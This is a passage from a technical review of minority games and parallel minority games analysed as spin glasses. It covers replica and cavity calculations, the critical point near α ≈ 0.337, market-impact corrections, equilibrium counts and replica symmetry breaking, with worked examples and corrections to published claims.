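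Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated 101 sites with an average of g = 21 to 151 agents per site. Agents were more likely to leave a site the more its population exceeded a reference value. They tried three reference values: the average g, the current population of the agent's other site, and the population the agent saw there on its last visit. The rule based on memory gave the lowest variance between sites for larger populations, but took much longer to settle. Eventually all agents stopped moving while the populations were still uneven, which Vemula and Biswas compared to a spin glass freezing before it reaches its ground state.

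*Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game* makes the comparison mathematical. Each agent's spin is +1 at its first site and −1 at its second. The energy is

E = Σ (n_l − N/D)²,

where n_l is the population of site l. Written in terms of the spins, E has random fields and couplings like those of the standard game, with sites in place of information states. The coupling between two agents is 0 if they share no site, ±1/4 if they share one and ±1/2 if they share both.

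These couplings can be frustrated in Toulouse's sense. If three agents have the same first site and different second sites, each pair has a coupling of +1/4, which favors opposite choices. The paper calls the game frustrated for a different reason: a move that relieves one site adds to the crowd at another. *Active-Absorbing Phase Transitions in the Parallel Minority Game* (Tyagi, Biswas and Chakraborti, 2025) gives the same reason. But this reason applies to any game in which agents move between sites, even one without conflict. For example, if three agents can choose between sites 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1 respectively, each can have a site to itself.

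### Is it the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model?

The mapping paper also contains the stronger claim that minimising E is exactly equivalent to finding the ground state of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The algebra shows only that E has the general form of a spin-glass energy. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of agents would have an independently drawn coupling. In the game, each site is an option for about 2N/D agents, so an agent shares a site with about 4N/D others. With 101 sites and 2,121 agents, that is about 84 others, and about 96% of pairs have no coupling.

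The difference persists in larger populations. If the number of sites grows in proportion to the number of agents, each agent keeps about the same number of partners. If the number of sites stays fixed, each agent gains partners, but E still depends only on the D site populations.

The paper also concludes that the optimum is hard to find because finding the ground state of a spin glass is hard in general. This does not follow. Writing a problem as a spin glass shows that a method for solving all spin glasses would also solve that problem, but not that the problem is as hard as the hardest spin glasses.

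Computer scientists had already solved this problem. *Semi-Matchings for Bipartite Graphs and Load Balancing* (Harvey, Ladner and colleagues, 2005) gives polynomial-time algorithms for assigning equal tasks to machines so that the variance of the loads is as small as possible, when each machine can handle only some of the tasks. The parallel game is the case with two machines per task. Borradaile, Iglesias and colleagues (2012), in *Egalitarian Graph Orientations*, also found a fast algorithm for the two-option case, which they encountered in telecommunications.

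Harvey and colleagues proved that an assignment is optimal exactly when it contains no "cost-reducing path". In the game, this is a chain of agents that leads from one site to another with at least two fewer agents. Each agent in the chain can move to the next agent's site, and the last can move to the final site. If they all move, the first site loses an agent, the final site gains one, and the number of agents at each site in between stays the same.

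For example, suppose site X has two agents that could move to Y, Y has one agent that could move to Z, and Z is empty. No single move makes the populations more even. But the agent at Y can move to Z without raising E, and then an agent at X can move to Y, which leaves one agent at each site.

In general, agents can reach the optimum from any arrangement through single moves that never raise E. If no single move lowers E, the populations along a cost-reducing path can fall by at most one from each site to the next. Agents on a suitable part of the path can then move one after another, starting from the emptier end. None of these moves raises E, and the last one lowers it. The landscape therefore has flat terraces, but not the separate valleys that are thought to trap a spin glass.

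*Efficient Load-Balancing through Distributed Token Dropping* (Brandt, Keller and colleagues, 2020) studies the same structure with customers who choose between two servers. A customer who moves from a server with n customers to one with n′ changes the sum of squared loads by −2(n − n′ − 1). The customer gains only if n > n′ + 1, and then the sum falls. So if customers move one at a time and only when they benefit, they soon reach a point where nobody wants to move.

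This arithmetic qualifies a claim in *Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games* (Biswas, Yaramati and colleagues, 2026) that the agents' own aims generally compete with the group's aim in the parallel game, though not in the ordinary one. The two aims agree for single moves. Problems can arise when many agents react to the same information and crowd into the same site. Vemula and Biswas use this to explain the weaker results of the rules that use current populations.

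Biswas and colleagues tested agents with four levels of information, from knowing only whether they were in the majority to knowing the populations of both sites. Agents became less willing to move as the run went on. Those who knew the population of their own site and guessed that of the other did best. Their variance kept falling, roughly as the inverse cube root of the run's length, while under the other rules it levelled off or seemed about to. This rule also put the most agents in the minority.

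If there are no barriers, something else must make the agents in Vemula and Biswas's simulations freeze. Vemula and Biswas attribute the freezing to outdated memory. An agent may have last visited its other site early on, when that site was very crowded. It stays where it is because it remembers the other site as worse, even though it might now gain by moving. The frozen state is therefore not necessarily a local minimum of E, although the mapping paper treats it as one. Agents who used current information never froze.

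Tyagi and colleagues studied a different kind of frozen state, in which agents stop moving because no site is crowded. It occurs when there is about one agent per site. In simulations with 500 sites, crowding persisted once agents outnumbered sites. Crowding increased as a power of the distance from this threshold, with an exponent of about 0.95 when agents compared their two sites and about 0.75 when they compared their site with the average. The first value agrees with the standard theory of systems that can become completely inactive. That theory does not need an energy function, so this result is not evidence for a spin glass.

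In the mapping paper's formulas, E is D times the variance, and the spin energy differs from E only by a constant that depends on the agents' fixed pairs of sites, so the energy and the variance must settle at the same time. Yet the paper reports that under the memory rule the energy appeared to settle much sooner than the variance, and it suggests that the energy does not weigh all fluctuations equally.

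The difference may come from how the results were plotted. Without the constant terms, the energy per agent is about σ²/g − 1, where σ² is the variance between sites and g is the number of agents per site. It is near 0 when the agents choose at random and approaches −1 as the populations even out. With 51 agents per site, a late fall in the variance from 2 to 1 would lower the energy per agent by only 0.02, which would hardly show on a graph that covers the full drop from 0 to nearly −1.

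## What the replica calculation computes

For one set of strategy tables, a computer can find the agents' long-run habits by minimising the predictability H. The replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses, gives the minimum value of H and the share of frozen agents for a typical large game, without requiring specific tables. It also gives the information ratio α at which the game changes phase. Challet and colleagues published the solution in 2000, and Marsili and colleagues set out the calculation step by step for any number of strategies.

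### From a minimum to an average

The calculation begins by replacing the search for the minimum of H with a sum. For a given set of tables, the partition function Z adds up exp(−βH) over all combinations of soft spins, where β is an inverse temperature. (The sum is an integral because soft spins vary continuously.) As β grows, the combinations with the lowest H increasingly dominate the sum, and −(ln Z)/β approaches the minimum of H. If there were only two combinations, with H equal to 1 and 3, this expression would be 0.87 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 2.

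Letting β go to infinity therefore gives the minimum. The temperature is a mathematical device and does not describe the agents' behavior. Challet and colleagues warn against confusing β with the learning rate Γ.

Z depends on the random tables, but in a large game nearly every draw of the tables gives almost the same minimum per agent. The average over all draws therefore describes a typical game, if we average ln Z rather than Z. Suppose the minimum of H is 0 in one draw out of 1,000 and 10 in all the others, and that Z is exp(−β × minimum). The average minimum is 9.99. Averaging ln Z and dividing by −β gives exactly 9.99. Averaging Z first, then taking the logarithm and dividing by −β, gives 6.9 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 5, because the exceptional draw contributes almost all of the average.

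Unfortunately, ln Z is hard to average, while whole powers of Z such as Z² and Z³ are much easier. The two are connected by an identity:

ln Z = limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0.

For Z = 5, ln Z is 1.609, and (Zⁿ − 1)/n is 1.746 at n = 0.1 and 1.622 at n = 0.01. The replica method derives a formula for the average of Zⁿ at whole numbers n, then lets n shrink to zero in that formula.

### Copies of the same game

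Z³ is the partition function of three copies, or replicas, of the game. The copies have the same strategy tables, but each has its own soft spins. The next step is to average Z³ over the tables.

In any information state, the total A of a copy is a sum over many agents with random tables, so it follows a normal distribution. Two copies a and b have correlated totals because they share their tables. The average of A_a × A_b is

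(N/2)(1 + Q_ab), where Q_ab = (1/N) Σ m_i^a m_i^b.

The 1 comes from agents whose two tables agree, since they act identically in every copy. Q_ab is the overlap of the two copies, which is 1 if all agents are frozen and make the same choices in both, and near 0 if their habits are unrelated. Averaging removes the tables and leaves only the overlaps. Only the mean and variance of the table entries matter, so games with continuous actions give the same results as games with actions of +1 and −1, as Marsili and colleagues point out.

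The average of Zⁿ is now an integral over all possible overlaps of exp(−βnN F), where F is a function of the overlaps. Because N multiplies F in the exponent, one set of overlaps dominates the integral when the population is large. If βn is 1 and N is 10,000, the integrand is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at overlaps where F is higher by 0.01. Physicists call the dominant set the saddle point and find it by setting the derivatives of F to zero.

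Letting n go to zero requires a form for the overlaps that makes sense when n is not a whole number. The simplest choice is replica symmetry, in which every pair of different copies has the same overlap q, and each copy has the same overlap Q with itself. Q is the average of m_i² from the earlier formula for the volatility. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, this assumption fails at low temperature because copies settle in different valleys, which makes some pairs more alike than others. Marsili and colleagues consider the assumption correct for the standard minority game because H has a single valley.

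Taking n to 0 is not rigorous, because a formula's values at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on do not determine its values near 0. For example, adding a multiple of sin(πn) changes the values near 0 but not those at whole numbers. However, two methods described below, which do not use copies, lead to the same equations.

### The equations

If H has only one lowest point, all copies reach it as β goes to infinity, and q approaches Q. The gap closes in proportion to 1/β, so the quantity

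χ = β(Q − q)/α

stays finite. This is the susceptibility, which measures how far the soft spins move when a weak outside influence tilts the agents' choices.

The saddle-point equations reduce the population to a single representative agent. In the form that Marsili and Challet give, this agent is subject to a random push x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its soft spin m is the value between −1 and 1 that minimises

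m²/2 − xm/z, with z = √(α/(1 + Q)).

The first term comes from the agent's coupling to itself and favours using both strategies equally. The second sums up the influence of the fixed biases and all the other agents. The solution is m = x/z if this lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise the nearer limit. An agent is therefore frozen if its push is stronger than z in either direction. The share of agents who are not frozen is

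u = erf(z/√2),

which is the probability that a standard normal number lies between −z and z.

Averaging m² over the possible pushes gives the first of the two main equations:

Q = 1 − u + [u − √(2/π) z exp(−z²/2)]/z².

The frozen agents contribute 1 − u, and the rest comes from those who still switch. The second equation gives the susceptibility, and the predictability follows from it:

χ = u/(α − u) and H/N = (1 + Q)/(2(1 + χ)²).

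In these equations, z depends on Q and Q depends on z. Ho, Chow and Chau, in *Study Of The Wealth Inequality In The Minority Game*, combine them into a single equation that gives α directly from z. For example, when z = 1, u is 0.683 and Q is 0.516, so α = z²(1 + Q) = 1.516. The table below shows this solution and three others. The last column gives σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2, where the second term comes from the agents' own switching.

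| α | z | Frozen agents | Q | χ | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.92 | 2.00 | 5% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 1.52 | 1.00 | 32% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 59% | 0.72 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.337 | 0.436 | 66% | 0.77 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

Going down the table, the number of agents rises while the number of information states stays the same. Predictability falls, more agents commit to one strategy, and losses per agent shrink. When α is large, σ²/N is close to 1 − 1/α and the game approaches coin tossing. Because z is then close to √α, the share of frozen agents falls roughly as exp(−α/2), in line with Challet and Marsili's earlier estimate, which ignored the agents' influence on one another.

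The solution also gives the distribution of the agents' preferences, m. Some agents have m = +1, some have m = −1, and the rest lie between, with a density proportional to exp(−(zm)²/2). At the transition, z is so small that this density is nearly flat, so the agents who still switch are spread almost evenly between the two extremes.

In the 2000 paper, Challet and colleagues define φ(z) = (1 − erf(z/√2))/2 and call it the fraction of frozen agents, but it counts only those at +1 or at −1, not both. Their distribution has weight φ(z) at each of these two values, so the total frozen fraction is 2φ(z). At the transition, φ(z) is about 0.33 and the total is about 0.66. Ho and colleagues define φ as the total and place half of it at each value.

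### The critical point

The susceptibility u/(α − u) becomes infinite when α equals u, the share of agents who are not frozen. Substituting α = u into α = z²(1 + Q) leaves an equation for z alone,

z(2 − u) = √(2/π) exp(−z²/2),

whose solution is z ≈ 0.436. This gives α_c ≈ 0.3374, Q ≈ 0.77 and about 66% frozen agents. Galla and De Martino's count of conditions against unfrozen agents led to the same relation between α_c and the frozen share, but it could not supply the number, because the frozen share was itself unknown.

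At this point σ²/N is about 0.11. With 1,001 agents, the typical imbalance between the two sides, measured by σ, is about 11, compared with 32 if every agent tossed a coin.

As α falls towards α_c, H approaches zero smoothly, in proportion to (α − α_c)², while χ grows as 1/(α − α_c). The share of frozen agents rises to 66%, then drops suddenly to zero at α_c, as Challet and Marsili had seen in simulations. Once H is zero, no strategy can keep pulling ahead of another, so no agent freezes.

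An infinite susceptibility means that an arbitrarily weak influence can change the agents' habits by a finite amount. Below α_c, the minimum of H is a flat region instead of a single point. H is zero throughout this region, so nothing resists movement within it. Many combinations of habits therefore minimise H equally well, and the replica calculation averages over all of them. This average need not resemble the state of any particular game. To select one combination, Marsili and colleagues add a small term to H that favours even use of both strategies, then let this term go to zero.

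The same reasoning applies to agents with more than two strategies. At the critical point, agents use α_c + 1 strategies on average. For two strategies this is 1.34, since 66% of agents use one and 34% use both. Marsili and colleagues solved the equations numerically for larger numbers of strategies S and found that α_c is very close to S/2 − 0.66. They suspected that α_c rises by exactly one half with each extra strategy, but could not prove it.

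### Simulations and limits

Challet and colleagues checked the predicted volatility against simulations of games with 64 information states and against a direct numerical minimisation of H. Marsili and colleagues simulated 101 agents with two to five strategies each, who always used their best-scoring strategy, and averaged over 100 draws of the strategy tables. In both studies, the theory matched the simulations above α_c. Below α_c, the prediction holds only for agents who learn slowly.

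The theory replaces sums over agents and states with normal distributions, which relies on N being large, so its predictions can be far off for small games. The three-agent game from earlier has two information states, so α is 0.67. At this value the equations predict H/N ≈ 0.07 and more than half of the agents frozen, but in that game H fell to zero and no agent froze. The transition is also less sharp in finite games than in the theory.

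Even for a large game, the theory predicts how many agents have each soft-spin value, but not which agents have it. Ho and colleagues studied how unequally wealth is distributed among the agents. In their simulations, inequality was greatest near the point where the agents coordinate best. They explained that some agents hold only poor strategies and cannot replace them, so they keep losing while others keep winning. Because the replica method does not provide the individual earnings needed to calculate inequality, they drew each agent's soft spin at random from the predicted distribution and computed earnings from that. For α above α_c, the result qualitatively reproduced the simulated trend.

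The calculation describes where the agents' habits end up, but not how long they take to get there or how scores fluctuate along the way.

### The cavity method

Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns (2022), in *The cavity method for minority games between arbitrageurs on financial markets*, derived the same equations without using copies. They calculated the effect of adding one agent to an existing population, an approach that also comes from spin-glass theory.

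The cavity field is the pull toward one of an agent's two strategies that the other agents and the fixed biases would create if the agent had no influence on the rest of the game. It is the counterpart of the push x in the replica solution, and it follows a normal distribution because it is a sum of many nearly independent terms. The agent's actual influence lowers the score of whichever strategy it favours. Other agents adjust their choices in response to the changed totals, which undoes part of this effect. The method assumes that each of these responses is small and proportional to its cause.

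For linear payoffs, their equations imply that the share of an agent's impact that survives the others' reaction is 1 − u/α, which equals 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the susceptibility. This share is about 55% at α = 1.5, about 18% at α = 0.5, and zero at α_c, where the other agents compensate completely. The same factor explains the formula for H. Before the agents respond to the bias in a given state, its average square is N(1 + Q)/2. Their response divides the bias by 1 + χ, and therefore divides H, the average squared bias, by (1 + χ)².

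Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns also show that a theory that leaves out the reaction altogether, as the simplest theory of a magnet does, wrongly predicts that every agent freezes, because nothing in it counteracts even the weakest preference. In a magnet to which that theory applies, the correlation between two spins is of order 1/N and can be neglected in a large system, but in the minority game the correlations are of order 1/√N and their combined effect does not vanish.

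The cavity solution agrees with the replica solution on α_c ≈ 0.3374 and on a frozen share of 0.6626 at the transition. It also predicts the distribution of A. In Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns' simulations with 4,100 agents and 2,050 information states, the totals followed the predicted bell curve. Its width corresponds to a typical imbalance of about 26, compared with 64 if agents chose by coin toss. With only 32 states, α is far below α_c and the method does not apply. The simulated totals in that case had extreme outliers.

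Unlike the replica calculation, the cavity method can follow the scores over time. Over periods much shorter than P rounds, the difference between an agent's two scores moves like a random walk. Over about P rounds, the agent's own impact becomes noticeable and pulls the difference back towards zero, unless the agent freezes. Over much longer periods, an unfrozen agent's choices look like tosses of a biased coin, with a bias given by its soft spin.

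Another independent derivation starts from the learning rule. Heimel and De Martino, in *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game*, studied a version in which agents update their scores according to the average result over all information states. They replaced the population with one effective agent, whose choice depends on random noise and its own past choices, and required the noise to have the statistics that a population of such agents would produce. Assuming the agents settle into a steady state and forget small early disturbances, they recovered the equations for Q, χ and the frozen share. Their simulations matched these equations closely for all α above α_c.

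### Is replica symmetry broken?

One should check that a replica-symmetric solution is stable. The standard test, which de Almeida and Thouless devised for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, lets the overlaps differ slightly from pair to pair and checks whether the differences grow. Challet and colleagues reported in 2000 that the solution of the standard minority game is stable at every α, as one would expect from the shape of H. De Martino and Marsili repeated this a year later in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*. In their analysis, replica symmetry breaks only when agents take account of their own market impact.

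Several later descriptions contradict this. Yeung and Zhang describe the phase below α_c as replica-symmetry-broken, because H has many minima there and the final state depends on the initial one. Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns write in their introduction that earlier work, including the replica calculation, showed a replica-symmetry-breaking transition, and that such a transition leads to many metastable states. Marsili and colleagues also list α_c as the value where replica symmetry breaking begins in the standard game, although in the same paper they call the symmetric solution correct for that game.

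Part of the explanation lies in the stability test. De Martino and Marsili's formula for the boundary of the stable region contained a small error, which Heimel and De Martino corrected. In the corrected formula, the boundary for the standard game is at α_c, where α equals the share of unfrozen agents. The solution therefore loses its margin of stability at the point where χ becomes infinite. Ritmeester and Meyer-Ortmanns note that the assumptions of the cavity method also fail there, and that in spin glasses such a failure generally indicates replica symmetry breaking.

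In the standard game, however, the failure comes from the flat region where H is zero. Below α_c, two copies can settle at different points in this region, so q stays smaller than Q even at infinite β. Any two copies still differ by about the same amount, so replica symmetry holds. It would break only if some pairs of copies were much more alike than others, as happens in a landscape with several valleys.

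The later statements are correct if they mean that the final state is not unique below α_c, or that a small disturbance there can have a lasting effect. They are also correct if they mean that α_c lies at the edge of a region where the symmetry breaks, since any positive market impact η breaks it below α_c. They are wrong if they mean that the standard game has many metastable states, where barriers keep agents from reaching a lower H. Every state in the flat region already has the lowest possible H, and agents can move between these states without raising it.

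The word "symmetry" is also confusing because Challet and Marsili had already used it for the equivalence of the two actions. That symmetry breaks above α_c, whereas the replica symmetry breaking that Yeung and Zhang describe would occur below it.

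## Many equilibria and metastable states

The standard game keeps its replica symmetry because its agents lower the predictability H, which is a convex function. Agents who allow for their own effect on the total instead lower the volatility σ², which has many separate minima. This change makes the game much more like a spin glass.

A metastable state of a magnet has more than the lowest possible energy, but the magnet leaves it only slowly. At zero temperature, such a state is a local minimum, which *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2024) defines as an arrangement in which flipping any single spin raises the energy. If a magnet flips one spin at a time, and only when this lowers the energy, it always ends in a local minimum because it can never return to an earlier arrangement. Above zero temperature, physicists describe a state by the average value of each spin, much as the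 soft spins describe the agents. A spin glass has exponentially many metastable states. The logarithm of their number, divided by N, is called the complexity.

The counterpart in the game is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Agents in the standard game need not stay at one, as the three-agent example showed, because they misjudge what would happen if they switched.

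### Counting one's own effect

After each round, a standard agent scores its unused strategy as if the total A would have been the same had it used that strategy. The market impact η measures how far agents correct this mistake. A strategy that prescribes a now changes its score by

−a × [A − η(a_used − a)] / P,

where a_used is the action the agent actually took. At η = 0 this is the standard rule. At η = 1 the bracket contains the total that would have resulted if the agent had used the strategy, so the score records what the strategy would really have earned.

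Agents do not need to work out these hypothetical payoffs. Marsili and colleagues obtain the same long-run behaviour by giving a fixed bonus of η/P to the strategy an agent has just used. This works even if agents learn only which side won, as in the original game, and so cannot calculate the corrected total.

With the correction, the score difference d_i moves on average by

−avg[ξ_i (Ω + Σ ξ_j m_j)] + η avg(ξ_i²) m_i

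over P rounds. The first part is the drift of the standard game. The whole expression is −½ times the slope of

H_η = H + η Σ avg(ξ_i²)(1 − m_i²),

so slow learners lower H_η. At η = 1, this is the formula for σ² when agents choose independently. (De Martino and Marsili's review prints a minus sign before η, which conflicts with its own statement that H₁ = σ².) The correction cancels the coupling of each agent to itself. Only the fields and the couplings between different agents remain, as in a Sherrington–Kirkpatrick magnet with random fields.

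An agent that calculates its payoff correctly also serves the group. Let B be the sum of the other agents' actions, so that A = a + B. The agent earns −aA = −1 − aB, and the group loses A² = 1 + 2aB + B². If the others don't change their actions, a switch that raises the agent's payoff therefore reduces the group's loss by twice as much. Similarly, in a magnet, a single spin flip that lowers the spin's own energy also lowers the total energy.

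### Why a small correction matters

If each of 10,000 agents has settled on a strategy at random, the imbalance is typically about 100. One agent's action changes it by about 1%, which seems negligible.

But agents compare their strategies over many information states. Suppose there are 5,000 states, and an agent's two strategies disagree in half of them. In those 2,500 states, the imbalance of about 100 favours the first strategy as often as the second. The sum of 2,500 such terms with random signs is about 50 × 100 = 5,000, or 1 when averaged over all 5,000 states. The agent's own action contributes only 1 in each state, but it always counts against the strategy the agent is using, so its contributions add up to 2,500, or ½ on average. The agent's own effect on the comparison is therefore about half as large as everyone else's combined effect, and this ratio does not shrink in a larger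 population with the same α.

Challet and colleagues and De Martino and Marsili compare this correction to the Onsager reaction term in spin glasses. A spin influences its neighbours, which then act back on it. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the effect returned through each neighbour is proportional to the square of their coupling, which is about 1/N. These N contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to an effect of order 1. A theory that treats the field on a spin as entirely external has to subtract this effect.

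The parallel is close but not exact. A spin's influence returns through its neighbours, while an agent's own action is part of the total it reacts to. Omitting the reaction term from the theory of a magnet makes the prediction wrong but doesn't affect the magnet, whereas in the game the agents themselves omit the correction, which changes how they behave.

### Equilibria in pure strategies

If all other agents' habits stay fixed, σ² changes linearly with m_i, so an agent that mixes its strategies can always move to m_i = +1 or −1 without raising σ². At the stable minima, known as equilibria in pure strategies, every agent sticks to one strategy. Since nobody switches, σ² equals H there.

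The game also has equilibria in which agents randomise. With one information state, for instance, nobody gains by deviating if everyone tosses a coin. These equilibria are saddle points of σ², meaning that σ² falls in some directions away from them, and De Martino and Marsili note in their review that learning never settles there.

The correction also benefits each agent individually. Marsili and colleagues showed that, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed, an agent's average payoff never falls as its η rises from 0 to 1. In the standard game, a strategy looks worse the more often an agent uses it, so the agent keeps returning to an inferior one. The correction reduces this bias and removes it at η = 1, where the agent settles on its best reply to the others. Above 1, agents overvalue the strategy they are already using and may get stuck with the worse one.

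### How many equilibria there are

A combination of definite choices is an equilibrium if every agent satisfies

s_i avg(ξ_i A) ≤ avg(ξ_i²) ≈ ½.

This means that, averaged over the states in which an agent's two tables disagree, the other agents lean towards the side opposite to the one it has chosen. De Martino and Marsili calculated the average number of combinations that pass this test, using a method that Alan Bray and Michael Moore had developed for spin glasses. The number grows exponentially with N at any fixed α. As α falls to 0, its exponential growth rate approaches that of 2^N, the number of all combinations. They also counted the equilibria directly in games of up to 20 agents, which have up to about a million combinations, and found very good agreement with the calculation.

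The table below uses their formula to give the number of equilibria for 100 agents, out of about 10^30 combinations, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. It also gives the loss per agent in the standard game with slow learning and equal starting scores. The last column is a lower bound on the loss in an equilibrium, which Challet and colleagues obtained from the replica-symmetric solution for σ². The bound is (1 − 1/√(πα))², or zero if α is below 1/π ≈ 0.32.

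| α | Equilibria for 100 agents | σ²/N in the standard game | Lower bound on σ²/N in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10^7 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^8 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10^11 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.44 | 0 |

In simulations, Marsili and colleagues found that losses in typical equilibria were close to the bound. Unlike in the standard game, losses at η = 1 keep falling as agents are added. Extra strategies also help, and with three per agent the bound reaches zero at α ≈ 0.72. In the standard game, they eventually push the population into the crowded phase.

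An average over random tables can mislead if a few rare draws have far more equilibria than the rest. The direct count suggests that this doesn't distort the total number, but it can distort the number of the best equilibria. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, de Chirico and Leuzzi (2026) explain in *Quenched complexity of marginal states in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass* that the averaged count is exact for the numerous metastable states at higher energies but fails for the lowest ones. At zero temperature, it predicts states with an energy of −0.791 per spin, below the ground state at −0.763. They averaged the logarithm of the number instead, with one step of replica symmetry breaking, and the predicted lowest energy moved to −0.765. De Martino and Marsili's formula counts good and bad equilibria together, so it does not show how many come close to the lowest possible loss.

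### Where replica symmetry breaks

At η = 1, the lowest states are combinations of definite choices, so they can be counted. Their entropy, the logarithm of their number, cannot be negative because at least one exists. But De Martino and Marsili found that the replica-symmetric solution gives a negative entropy at every α. At α = 1, their formula gives about −0.13 per agent, which for 100 agents would mean about e^(−13) lowest states. Replica symmetry is therefore broken for fully corrected agents at any α.

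For smaller η, the boundary follows from the shape of H. For the agents who still switch, the curvature of H in its flattest direction is proportional to (1 − √(u/α))², where u is the share of these agents. The correction subtracts an amount proportional to η from the curvature in every direction. When the flattest direction starts to curve downwards, the symmetric solution becomes unstable. The review by De Martino and Marsili gives the condition as

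u = α(1 − √η)².

Their 2001 paper instead printed α[1 − η(1 + χ)]² = 1, which puts the boundary at α = 1 as η goes to 0. Heimel and De Martino corrected this error by replacing the 1 on the right with u. The corrected equation is equivalent to the one in the review, because 1 + χ equals 1/√η on the boundary.

Combining the corrected condition with the equation for Q gives the same equation for z that fixes the critical point of the standard game. Everywhere on the boundary, therefore, about 66% of agents are frozen and Q ≈ 0.77, and

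α = 0.3374 / (1 − √η)².

This puts the boundary at α_c for η = 0, 0.72 for η = 0.1 and 1.35 for η = 0.25, and the boundary value grows without limit as η approaches 1. Replica symmetry is broken at all α below the boundary. Heimel and De Martino found that the population begins to retain a long-term memory of early disturbances on the same line.

### One step of symmetry breaking

De Martino and Marsili described the region below the boundary by sorting the replicas into groups, with larger overlaps within groups than between them. This is one step of replica symmetry breaking, the simplest alternative to treating all pairs of replicas alike.

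The solution has three regimes. Just below the boundary, some agents still mix their strategies. At lower α, all agents play pure strategies, and the solution no longer depends on η as long as η is positive. Two different equilibria typically overlap only partly. Below α₀ ≈ 0.090, H_η also falls to zero, so agents could in principle remove the whole loss to leading order in N.

The value 0.090 is approximate. The symmetric solution put the corresponding point at 0.318, and De Martino and Marsili expected that an exact solution would need infinitely many steps. A counting argument shows that the loss cannot reach zero at any positive α. There are 2^N combinations of definite choices, and the probability that any given one makes all αN totals small at once falls exponentially with N. If the target for σ²/N is below about 0.37 × 4^(−1/α), a typical game has no combination that meets it. At α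 = 0.09 this limit is about 10^(−7), which is negligible in practice. Challet and colleagues also stated that σ²/N stays above zero for every positive α.

De Martino and Marsili report that the one-step values of σ²/N at η = 1 agree very well with simulations and much better than the symmetric solution.

### The jump in volatility

Above α_c, volatility changes smoothly with η. In simulations by Marsili and colleagues at α ≈ 0.63, it fell gradually as η rose from zero. According to the corrected boundary, replica symmetry breaks at η ≈ 0.07 for this α, although the caption to the same results in De Martino and Marsili's review gives η = 0.

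Below α_c, any positive η makes the volatility drop abruptly. At α ≈ 0.079, the replica solution for slow learners with equal starting scores gives σ²/N ≈ 0.46 at η = 0, while the one-step solution gives zero for every positive η. Marsili and colleagues saw a jump at this α both in simulations of the game and in numerical minimisation of H_η. They write that the drop can be several orders of magnitude for fast learners, whose crowding makes the standard game much worse.

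The jump comes from the flat region of H, where the standard agents' learning favours no combination of habits over another. The η term in H_η penalises switching between strategies. However small it is, this penalty breaks the tie in favour of combinations in which as many agents as possible commit to one strategy. H_η changes only slightly, but σ² changes a lot because it depends on how much the agents switch. In the three-agent game, a small η would move the agents along the line H = 0 from a loss of 1.46 to the minimum of 1.

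This push weakens as η gets smaller, so a population with a tiny η would take a very long time to reach the low-volatility state.

At η = 0, a small change in the starting scores shifts the final state slightly within one connected region. For positive η, the minima are separate points, so a small change usually makes no difference, but for certain starting scores it sends the population to another equilibrium.

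### From many equilibria to a glass

Having exponentially many equilibria does not by itself show that a game behaves like a glass, in which a system gets trapped far from its best state. In the game with one information state, all the even splits are equilibria, and a member of the majority can change sides without changing the loss, so the population can move from one equilibrium to another without crossing a barrier. De Martino and Marsili's formula also gives the most equilibria at small α, where there are few conditions to satisfy and coordination is easiest.

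*A Simple Approach to the Complexity of Mean Field Ising Spin Glasses* (2026) describes local minima as natural trapping points for a system that only lowers its energy, but says that they impede its exploration only if they are sufficiently stable. The metastable states of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model are mostly fragile. According to de Chirico and Leuzzi, nearly all of them are marginal below the critical temperature, meaning that each has a direction in which the system can move with almost no resistance.

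Research on other disordered systems gives further reasons for caution. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024), a review, describes a problem in which an algorithm that moves steadily downhill can recover a hidden signal even when there are exponentially many false minima. Replica symmetry breaking does not necessarily mean that downhill movement will fail either. In a model inspired by tissues whose cells leave no gaps, *Dynamical mean field theory for models of confluent tissues and beyond* (2023) found that downhill movement reached zero energy well past the point where replica symmetry breaks. The replica calculation weighs all the lowest states equally, while a system moving downhill stops at the first one it reaches.

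The evidence for metastable states in the minority game is mixed. De Martino and Marsili's solution shows that for positive η the best combinations of strategies fall into groups, as in a spin glass, with combinations in the same group more alike than those in different groups. But they did not measure the barriers between equilibria or how many starting points lead to each one. Their simulations suggest that agents are not trapped far from the optimum. The one-step calculation describes the best equilibrium, while the simulated values come from whichever equilibria learning reached, so if the two agree closely, learning must end near the best one.

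Agents can also fail to reach any equilibrium. In *Learning to coordinate in a complex and non-stationary world*, Marsili, Mulet and colleagues studied agents who fully accounted for their own effect but forgot old scores at a rate λ/P per round. At α = 0.1, they first let the agents find an equilibrium without forgetting, then slowly increased λ. The agents stayed coordinated until λ reached about 0.46 times the learning rate Γ.

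Agents who started with equal scores did worse. Depending on λ and Γ, they always, sometimes or never reached the coordinated state, even though it was stable for agents already in it. Those who failed to reach it kept switching strategies, and the total fluctuated widely. Marsili, Mulet and colleagues call this condition metastable, but it is not a local minimum of σ², because the agents have not settled on any combination of strategies. It results from forgetting and fast learning, so counting the minima of σ² would not reveal it.

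They also let the environment change by redrawing all agents' actions for one randomly chosen information state every 1,000 rounds. Some forgetting then helped, because the agents relied less on outdated scores. With more forgetting, σ²/N jumped between about 0.01 and about 1 as the agents repeatedly found and lost a good equilibrium.

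## What plays the part of temperature

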